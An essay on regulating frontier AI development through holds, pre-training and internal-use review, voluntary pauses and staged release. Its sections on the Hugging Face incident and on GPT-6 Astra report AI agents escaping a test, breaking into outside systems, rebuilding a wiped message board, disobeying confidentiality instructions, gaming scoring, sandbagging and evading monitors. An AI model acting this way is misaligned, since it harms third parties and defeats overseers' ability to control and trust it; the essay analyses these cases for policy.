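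The Constitution allows some licensing even of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must bear the burden of proof and go to court promptly, and may hold a film back only for a short, fixed period until a judge rules. In 1979 a federal judge went further and barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after another publication printed similar information.

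Anthropic's draft bill fits the *Freedman* conditions well, since the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a judge. The drawback is that the department would have to gather evidence of imminent catastrophe from a developer that knows far more than it does, while the model was about to launch or already in use.

*Freedman* also suggests a compromise. Congress could require every covered model to wait for a short period, perhaps 30 days, and let officials extend it only if they persuade a judge. The developer would know how long officials could delay release without a court ruling, and testers would not lose their chance to examine a model because a rival had launched first. Whether the courts would accept 30 days as "short" is uncertain, and the review would still come after the developer had paid for the model.

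## Review before training and internal use

A 30-day wait before release would begin only when the model is finished, and by then the developer's own staff may already be using it. Several proposals would therefore have a model reviewed before training starts, at set points during training, or before employees can use it. The case for earlier review is that training commits a large sum of money, a model can do harm before the public has access to it, and a developer can profit from a model it never releases.

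### What a review at release misses

The cost of training is currently the weakest of these reasons. In the earlier example of a model that costs $0.5 billion to train and would bring benefits of $10 billion, the training cost rarely changes a careful reviewer's answer. But Belfield expected training runs to cost billions of dollars, and later tens of billions, if the trends of 2024 continued. If the same model cost $8 billion to train and its expected harm was between $2 billion and $10 billion, the answer would depend on whether the review came before or after training.

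The risk that a regulator will refuse to approve a model's release deters a developer less if the developer can still use the model internally. Suppose a model costs 50 to train and would earn 80 from customers. If it has no other use, the developer should train it only if the chance of approval is above 62.5 per cent. If the model would also save the developer 60 by writing code and running experiments, training it is profitable even if the regulator is certain to forbid the release.

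Those savings may already be large. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold within six months. Neither figure measures the work's value, but both companies clearly benefit from a model before they sell it.

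Internal use also carries risks. Researchers often work with versions that lack the safeguards of the public product. Transformer points out that a malicious employee could use such a model for a cyberattack, and that a model trusted with research code could spoil experiments without anyone noticing. Until the summer of 2026, critics of internal deployment had to rely mostly on hypothetical examples like these.

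### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were running with reduced safeguards. They went beyond their task by communicating through channels they were not supposed to use, reaching the internet and getting into other organisations' systems.

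METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks) had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

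OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to a United Nations scientific panel. *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who has the authority to stop an AI project, summarises the panel's findings (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). At one point OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had been using, but the agents set up another board within days of the tests restarting.

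The incident shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and eventually found four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. At roughly one in 35,000 records, such cases are rare enough for a short test to miss.

It is less clear what kind of review would have prevented the attack. The models were being tested, as a safety reviewer would want, and requiring more tests of that kind could have exposed outsiders to more danger. A forecast of the model's abilities would not have helped much if the forecaster assumed that the test environment was sealed. It would have been more useful for someone to ask, before the run began, whether the environment could contain a model that was good at hacking.

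### From advance notice to approval

The lightest proposal is advance notice of training runs, so that officials know which runs to watch. This works only if nobody trains a model in secret, so Belfield would also have auditors check how the largest data centres use their chips. In one method, the auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The check doesn't reveal what the chip was computing. Governments could deny advanced chips to companies that refuse to take part.

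The next step is a risk assessment or safety case before the training run. Belfield would have it cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, and the developer's security and testing plans. This stretches the idea of a safety case a little. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment in a given context, which an untrained model lacks, although *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the term to decisions about development as well. A case for training therefore has to argue that the training itself is safe, so containment and security matter more than what customers might do.

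OpenAI proposed something similar for itself on 29 September 2026, in guidelines that cover only the reinforcement learning stage. Before a run, the team would write a safety case for review by several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, each of these managers should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews, and training would stop automatically if nobody responded to a serious alarm in time.

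Individual vetoes are an improvement on a committee because one worried manager can stop a training run without winning a vote. But everyone with a veto would work for the company that wants the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, the company described them as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers.

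Under the strictest proposal, a regulator has to approve each training run. Belfield compares this with the permission governments already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Amodei moved towards this position during 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November he called for a law that could also block training when a model's safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. Companies would have to assess the risks before training each new frontier model or using it internally.

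Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead give the power to refuse to an independent team inside each developer, paid from a common fund so that no company pays its own supervisor. A named person on that team could stop training runs above a stated size, the release of models above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed environment. A contract could create this power before any law did. In October 2026, they found no developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

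The paper argues mostly by analogy with bank supervisors, referees and factory workers who may halt the production line. It acknowledges that none of the theory behind it proves the measures would work. In one of its examples, Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concern about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor with the power to order a stop might hesitate in the same way.

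### Can anyone judge a model before it exists?

The main objection to all these reviews, which is largely correct, is that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting whether it will be able to break into a computer network or will lie about what it has done.

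In late November, OpenAI's leaders proposed basing capability limits on perplexity and other tests. Whenever a model was about to cross a limit, the company developing it would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks perplexity scores are hard to compare across laboratories and do not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Much recent progress has come from such reasoning, so a regulator who relied on perplexity alone would miss it.

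Tests of a finished model can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited use by staff, failed in new ways the company's tests before deployment had not caught. In one case, Transformer reports, it ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on a public website. If OpenAI could not foresee this when it had the model to test, a regulator reading a proposal months earlier could not have foreseen it either.

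But a regulator can approve a training run without approving the model it will produce. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission certifies a reactor design, it accepts a prediction of how the plant will behave, which engineers can calculate. For a training run, a regulator can instead approve a plan that states how much computing power the run will use, how the developer will contain and guard the model, when the developer will stop to test it, which results will end the run, and who makes that decision. The regulator needs to know whether the plan would catch a dangerous model in time, but doesn't need to predict whether the model will be dangerous.

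| | Approving a design | Approving a plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the reviewer must predict | How the finished system will behave | Whether the tests and containment will work |
| Best evidence | Calculation and experience with similar systems | Attacks on the test environment, results from earlier runs |
| What approval allows | Building the whole system | Work up to the next hold point |
| Likely mistake | A dangerous system that looks safe on paper | Tests that miss the danger, or limits set too high |

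Much of the plan covers things that exist before the training run. After another escape in September, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. An inspector could have ordered the same exercise in the spring without knowing anything about the models that later escaped.

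Hold points during the run also reduce the pressure from money already spent. Suppose a run costs 500 and the model would bring benefits of 600. Before training, a reviewer who weighs costs against benefits should refuse the run if the expected harm is above 100. After the developer has spent 30 per cent of the money, this limit on acceptable harm rises to 250 (600 minus the 350 still to pay). For a finished model it is 600. An early hold point keeps most of the reviewer's freedom to refuse and provides a partly trained model to test, which a review before training does not.

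Hold points can miss dangers that appear later. A model that cannot complete a hacking task a third of the way through training may be able to by the end, and reinforcement learning can change its behaviour again. Developers therefore have to keep testing and allow a margin for what the model might learn before the next test. If they stop at 10, 30 and 60 per cent of a 100-day run and each stop takes five days, the run takes 115 days. The chips can do other work during the stops, so the main drawback is the delay.

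A regulator would still need judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a rule fixed in advance only moves discretion to the people who define the trigger and decide whether a result has met it. To address this, they propose publishing, before the run, what the developer must complete before the next step. As with a ban on building on an empty flood plain, the developer agrees to the limit while compliance is still cheap. Publishing the requirements also gives investors some protection against hold-up, because a regulator that has approved the stopping rules will find it harder to add new ones halfway through.

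### Where a training run begins

A reactor permit applies to one plant on one site. It is harder to say what a training permit applies to, because a developer can put the same base model through reinforcement learning many times, with different rewards and different results. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it hoped to use the base model for further runs and future versions of GPT-6. Those versions would need no new pretraining, so a regulator who reviewed only pretraining would miss them.

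Rules based on computing power have the same problem. Suppose review is compulsory for any run above 100 units. A developer pretrains a base model with 80 units, then runs three rounds of reinforcement learning with 30 units each. The final model has used 170 units, but no single run exceeded 100. If the rule counts the total instead, the first round of reinforcement learning needs a review, and so does every later adjustment, however small.

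A workable rule might require a new review whenever the total computing power used in training has grown by half since the last one. In this example, the developer would need a review before the first round of reinforcement learning, when the total would reach 110, and again before the third. Computing power is only a rough guide to risk, since a short round of training with new tools could add more risk than a long one without them. The rule would therefore need another trigger, such as a jump in test results or a model's first access to the internet.

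Developers also use models to help train other models, by having them write training examples or grade answers. OpenAI's September guidelines say a developer should be able to trace every such use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Without that record, a developer could stop using a misaligned model but leave its influence in the next one.

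### Review of internal use

The start of internal use is easier to identify, because someone has to give employees access. OpenAI already has some rules for this stage. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the highest risk level, Critical, regardless of whether OpenAI plans to release it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment test before more staff could use the model.

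OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with American and European law in mind, covers models released to outsiders but only some cases of internal use. OpenAI has since asked California to go further and legally require developers to monitor frontier models for signs of serious incidents during training and evaluation.

Amodei's proposal would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Under the proposal, the developer could still sell the model during the wait, so the rule should cost less than delaying the model's release for the same time.

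The summer's events suggest that 14 days is too short. OpenAI's staff, with full access to their own systems, needed about two months to understand what they first saw in May. One case isn't enough to establish how long a wait should be, and the company may now recognise the signs sooner. But a wait of 60 to 90 days would be at least about as long as it took to discover the mistake.

Enforcement is difficult because outsiders can see when a company launches a product but not when its engineers start using one. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as an employee. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wants them to check the training process as well as finished models. They could notice an undeclared use, but under his September plan they could only report it.

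### The pauses of 2026

Developers had promised for years to halt development if their safeguards were inadequate, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of company policies, documented these commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

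Anthropic's pledge had the same problem as a government's promise not to build dams. The company made the pledge when it had little to lose by stopping, and withdrew it once rivals were close and it had more to lose. Because Anthropic could change the policy by itself, the pledge offered no protection when it was most likely to matter.

Both companies stopped some of their work later in the year, OpenAI more often. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first switched off frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or reach the internet, and let each project resume only after a check. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest commercial models. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run for longer, while researchers used smaller runs to test the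 safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. On 20 September a research model reached the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again.

In August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November, it postponed pretraining its next flagship model to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

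| What stopped | How long | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, summer 2026 | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | At least until 18 August | OpenAI first wanted smaller runs, tests of its safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Simulated attacks, repairs and a ban on internet access |
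| Anthropic: pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still in force in early December; Anthropic may extend it |

None of these pauses stopped all of a company's work. OpenAI said its summer pause "did not halt all research", and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up for part of its delay. The pauses also covered different work. OpenAI's summer pause would not have affected a new pretraining run, while Anthropic's delay leaves it free to improve existing models.

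### Evidence for binding review

The pauses show that a developer can stop in the middle of training and start again. A developer can save a model's weights and return to them weeks later, whereas a half-finished reactor loses money and may deteriorate. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's new control system halts the output of a research project within 35 seconds of an order. If a regulator ordered a hold, developers would therefore already know how to carry it out.

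OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays also suggest that companies can afford short holds. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays", and its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, yet the company remained at the frontier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced a six-week delay to its next model. Share prices move for many reasons, but the announcement did not cause a sell-off.

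The pauses are much weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to an order, because each company chose when to stop, how much to stop and what would count as good enough to resume. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Under binding review, someone other than the developer would have to approve resuming work, which could take much longer than 11 days.

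Circumstances also made stopping easier. OpenAI was under investigation and had just seen its models attack another company. thezvi judged in late September that Anthropic had a clear edge among the most capable models. Anthropic's delay in November is consistent with the policy it adopted in February, which allows for a pause when the company is ahead. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic behaves when it is behind and its safeguards are not ready.

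A binding rule could also give developers a reason to search less carefully for incidents, if every discovery could lead to an official halt of unknown length. Figueroa and colleagues found the same problem with fines. When the companies searched their own records in 2026 and published the incidents they found, they knew that they would decide what happened next. A regulator could reduce the problem by limiting the length of a first halt and by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. Embedded evaluators would also leave the developer with less to conceal.

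In one respect, binding review might be easier on developers than their voluntary pauses were. OpenAI said it had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If all of them had to stop at the same hold points, each would be delayed but would lose little ground to the others. They could still lose ground to Chinese developers, whose models he puts no more than six to twelve months behind. If an American rule added six weeks to every model and Chinese developers kept their pace, that lead could be gone within four to eight models.

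## Staged release

Holds placed on a model during training and internal use end when the developer lets outsiders use it, but the developer doesn't have to give everyone access at once. In a staged release, the developer offers the model to more users, or with more functions, in steps that each depend on evidence from the last. This limits the damage a dangerous model can do while people discover the danger.

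The product in the earlier worked comparison had a 60 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 60 and a 40 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100, and waiting for a review cut the benefit to 54. Suppose 5 per cent of users get the product during the wait, and their experience reveals whether it is harmful. A good product then brings a benefit of 54.3, because the early users do not have to wait, and a harmful one causes a loss of 5. The expected value of staged release is 0.6 × 54.3 − 0.4 × 5, or about 30.6. That is less than the 32.4 from a perfect review, but more than the 28.4 from a review that misses one harmful product in ten.

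Staging limits the harm at stake, but not the money, because the developer has already paid for the training.

### What can change between stages

The simplest way for a developer to limit a release is to cap the number of users. It can also give everyone the model but hold back some functions, such as the ability to search for security flaws. Or it can offer one model with different safeguards for different users, so that a vetted hospital can make requests that the public version would refuse.

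The kind of access matters too. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on OpenAI's first staged release, set out six options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), ordered from most closed to most open. A developer can keep the model entirely to itself, release it gradually, offer it through a website, offer it through an API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software, let people download the weights, or publish everything, including the training data and code. Gradual release fits awkwardly on this scale because it is a way of moving between the other options.

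Limiting how many people can use a model and limiting what it can do reduce different risks. A small group of users can still do great harm if one of them is malicious and the model has few safeguards. A model with its hacking capabilities blocked may still give millions of people bad medical advice. A developer therefore has to decide which risk it is worried about before choosing what to limit.

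### Reactor power and drug trials

In a 1961 opinion by Justice Brennan, the U.S. Supreme Court described a strict form of staging, in which the owner of the Lake Erie reactor could not run it at its full 100,000 kilowatts before mastering several lower levels. The AEC had to hold a full public hearing at each step and be fully satisfied before it allowed the next.

A reactor at a tenth of its full power produces about a tenth of the heat, and radioactive waste builds up more slowly in its fuel, so an accident at low power usually does less damage. The 1966 partial meltdown at Fermi 1 happened while operators were still raising the power, and it caused no abnormal release of radioactivity outside the plant. But earlier operation at lower power had not revealed the loose plate that caused the meltdown.

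Drug trials also start small. In the United States, phase 1 usually tests a drug's safety on 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests for an effect in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The FDA estimates that about 70 per cent of drugs move from phase 1 to phase 2 and about a third of those move on to phase 3, so fewer than a quarter of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach phase 3. Some of the others stop because the company runs out of money or interest, but the stages don't lead automatically to approval.

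A stage also has to last long enough for harm to appear. In a phase 1 trial in London in 2006, doctors gave six volunteers an antibody called TGN1412 at intervals of about ten minutes. All six had received it before anyone realised how dangerous it was, and all became critically ill. European regulators now advise treating one volunteer first and waiting before treating the next.

A stage can stop a release only if it is a hold point, where a named decision-maker must approve the next step using criteria fixed before the results are known. A developer that sets the criteria afterwards can pick ones that the results already satisfy, and a stage that leads automatically to the next one only delays the release.

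A reactor project clearly could not advance to the next step without a decision by the AEC. The criteria were looser, since "high safety standards" left a lot to the AEC's judgement. Drug trials have firmer criteria, because the company must write down in advance which result will count as success. An ethics committee must also approve each trial. But the FDA does not license each phase separately. It can stop a trial if it has concerns, and the company needs its explicit approval only before selling the drug.

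### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in AI in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. According to its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts. It published the parameters, or weights, of the smallest version in February, followed by versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

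OpenAI said it continued the staged release because it had found "minimal evidence of misuse", had seen beneficial uses, and had learned from its partners and from discussions about responsible publication. But it had not said in advance how much misuse would make it stop, and it made each release decision itself.

The evidence was also weak. Anyone who had downloaded GPT-2 could run it privately, so OpenAI might not learn of misuse. Each step released a more capable model, so finding no misuse of a small model was little evidence of what people would do with a larger one. When operators raise a reactor's power, by contrast, they learn about the same reactor they will later run at full power.

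*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, describes OpenAI's aim in staging the release of GPT-2 as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The extra time can be useful even if a stage produces no evidence, but it ends when someone else publishes an equivalent model. In August 2019, two recent graduates released a recreation of the largest version of GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

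### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

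Project Glasswing started with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements, which applied to the partner rather than the model. Anthropic named no result that the first 50 had to produce before others could join.

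The developer set a vague condition for general access, saying it would first need "highly robust safeguards", which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which Nolan (2026) described in Fortune as the first widespread release from this more powerful class of models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. The public version has far stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. It had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so they may simply have finished the work the week of the launch. But Anthropic had never said what safeguards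 would be good enough, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met its standard or relaxed it.

Three days after the launch, the export-control order made Anthropic suspend both models. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws. A set of American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved their access on 26 June. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. As with GPT-5.6 that summer, officials outside the company controlled the next step of the release, but they published no criteria for it.

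### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI limited who could use GPT-6 Astra and which functions they could use. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would get access for advanced security work first, followed by other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

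OpenAI published much more evidence for Astra than it had for GPT-2. In tests of ways to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent is less reassuring against a persistent attacker. If someone tried ten tricks, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 59 per cent of the time. The attacker would still need to get past OpenAI's other safeguards, so the chance of a successful attack is lower.

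This evidence supported the initial release, but OpenAI did not say what would have to happen before a wider one. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI therefore announced the wider release before it could have any results from the limited one.

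The wait was short, but TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout frustrated users and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. The complaints came from people who did not yet have the model, so a developer can face pressure to widen access before it has many customers to lose.

New products built on a released model can also change its risk. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's published safety report to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An always-on agent has many more chances to fail than a chatbot that answers a few questions a day, so a developer should treat such a product as a new release stage even if the model is the same.

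The table compares these releases with the two older designs.

| Release | Criteria for the next step | Who decides | If nobody decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor power, 1961 rules | The AEC's safety standards | The AEC, after a public hearing | Power stays at its current level |
| US drug trials | Results specified before each trial | The company and an ethics committee; the FDA before sale | The drug does not advance |
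| GPT-2 | None stated in advance | OpenAI | The larger model stays private |
| Mythos Preview | Security requirements for new partners | Anthropic, after working with the US government | Access stays limited |
| GPT-6 Astra, public version | None stated in advance | OpenAI | Access widens within days, as announced |

### What a clean record proves

Suppose early users run a model 10,000 times without a failure. If the uses are independent and each has the same chance *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so 3 in 10,000 is a 95 per cent upper bound on *p*. Statisticians call the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials the *rule of three*.

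If the public then uses the model 10 million times a day, it would fail about 3,000 times a day at that rate. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but there were too few early uses to rule out 3,000 failures a day. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million uses without a failure. At 100,000 uses a day, an early stage would have to last 300 days, much longer than a model usually leads the market.

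Expanding a release in smaller steps limits the number of failures that could occur before the next review. If a system has had no failures so far, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of uses. At that rate, a next stage with ten times as many uses would have about 30 failures on average, whatever the scale.

| Uses so far without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Uses in the next stage | Failures the bound allows |
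| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 million | 30 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 10 million | 30 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 10 million | 3,000 |

Whether 30 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. A shop can tolerate 30 mistaken refunds, but nobody should accept 30 break-ins at hospitals. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, no practical number of uses without a failure is enough, and the developer needs other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the skill to cause that harm.

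The calculation also assumes that uses are independent, but early uses rarely are. If 50 companies each run a model 200 times, that makes 10,000 uses, but a fault may depend on how a company has set up its computers. In that case, the developer has tested only 50 set-ups, and the upper bound is about 6 per cent of companies.

Some failures take time to appear. For example, a model might plant a flaw in a program, and nobody might exploit it for months. If such flaws usually take 60 days to come to light, and only 1,000 of the 10,000 uses happened at least 60 days ago, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. Such delays are realistic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had sent unauthorised traffic about two months before OpenAI understood what it meant.

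People may also miss failures completely. If monitoring catches only one in ten, the bound again rises to 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses. If it catches none of the failures that matter, a clean record sets no bound on them.

A model that deliberately hides its failures would therefore undermine the method. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage the researchers had requested. These results do not show whether Astra tends to behave this way without such instructions. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a developer that cannot rule out hidden failures should not treat a month without observed failures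 as strong evidence that a model is safe.

A human attacker who finds a way past a model's safeguards during a small trial has little reason to use it then, because the developer is watching closely and can fix the weakness before most people have access.

### A model of mandatory testing

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study when the law should make a developer test its product on a small group before selling it to everyone. In their model, one developer chooses how novel its product will be. A more novel product is more useful, but its harm to the public is more uncertain. In the first of two periods, the developer can either sell to everyone or test on a few people. By the second period, everyone knows how harmful the product is, and the developer can sell it or withdraw it.

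The developer bears the harm only as one person among many. Let *u* be the product's value to a user, *h* the harm to each person in the same units, and *N* the size of the public. The developer will sell if *h* is at most *u*, but society gains only if *h* is at most *u*/(*N* + 1). With a value of 100 and a public of 99 people, the developer would sell a product that does 50 units of harm to each person, but society gains only if that harm is at most 1.

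A regulator can block harmful products after the test, but the developer will still choose a design that is too risky. Full liability solves both problems if the developer can pay for all the harm. The problems are harder to solve when the developer can lose no more than its revenue.

Suppose a product would bring in 100 in sales and is equally likely to be harmless or to cause harm of 1,000. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value to society of 100 − 500, or −400. The developer keeps the 100 if the product is harmless and roughly breaks even if it isn't, because damages would take all the revenue. It therefore expects to gain about 50 and has little reason to test first. If the law requires a small test, the developer learns whether the product is harmful before selling it widely, and it gains nothing by selling a harmful one.

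Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best possible result, even when liability is capped. The developer doesn't need a regulator's approval to release the product. The main drawback is that testing delays some products that were safe enough to sell at once.

This conclusion depends on a test that exposes almost nobody yet reveals the harm completely. By the rule of three, no small trial can do that for rare failures. The conclusion also depends on the developer being able to undo the release, and on the legal system being able to measure the harm and trace it to the right product.

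Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a revision under the same title that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a different conclusion. In this version, a test may reveal nothing, and even a successful one leaves some doubt. Developers are also more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic they are. Liability now fails even if a developer could pay for all the harm it caused, because a developer that believes its product is harmless doesn't expect to pay damages.

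The best policy in this version is testing followed by approval. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or only a test with a limit on the number of users. It then uses the test results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. More than 50 financial regulators and other agencies have set up similar schemes, called sandboxes, in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers.

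The revision also includes a formula for the size of the test. Let κ be the number of users that guarantees an informative result. A smaller test with μ users has a (μ/κ)^α chance of producing one, where α is less than 1. The best number of users is

μ = κ × (αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. Here Λ compares the future value of the information with the expected net harm from adding one more user to the test. For example, with α at one half, a public of 1 million, κ at 100,000 and Λ at 0.04, the test should have 4,000 users and would have a 20 per cent chance of being informative. If the information were twice as valuable, the best test would have 16,000 users and a 40 per cent chance.

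Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of a developer limiting a release to learn about the risks. The example fits only partly, because Anthropic described the programme mainly as a way to help defenders fix their software. The regulator in the paper's model also considers only society's welfare, so it never approves a second stage just because the first customers are pleased or the developer needs the income.

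### Pressure to take the next step

A real regulator would face that pressure, but staging gives it an option between full approval and withdrawal, which is to leave the model with its current users and release it no further. Suppose each tenth of the market gets a benefit of 10 from a model and suffers expected harm of 12, and withdrawing the model would instead cause those users a loss of 5 from disruption. A regulator that discovers this after a full release should leave the model in place, because society would lose 20 by keeping it and 50 by withdrawing it. If only a tenth of the market has the model, the regulator can stop the release there, and society loses 2.

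This advantage shrinks as access grows. Each stage brings in customers who build the model into their work, and the developer may hire staff and order chips because it expects more customers. By the last stage, refusing to expand access affects nearly as many people as withdrawing the model would. Reviews are therefore most useful in the early stages.

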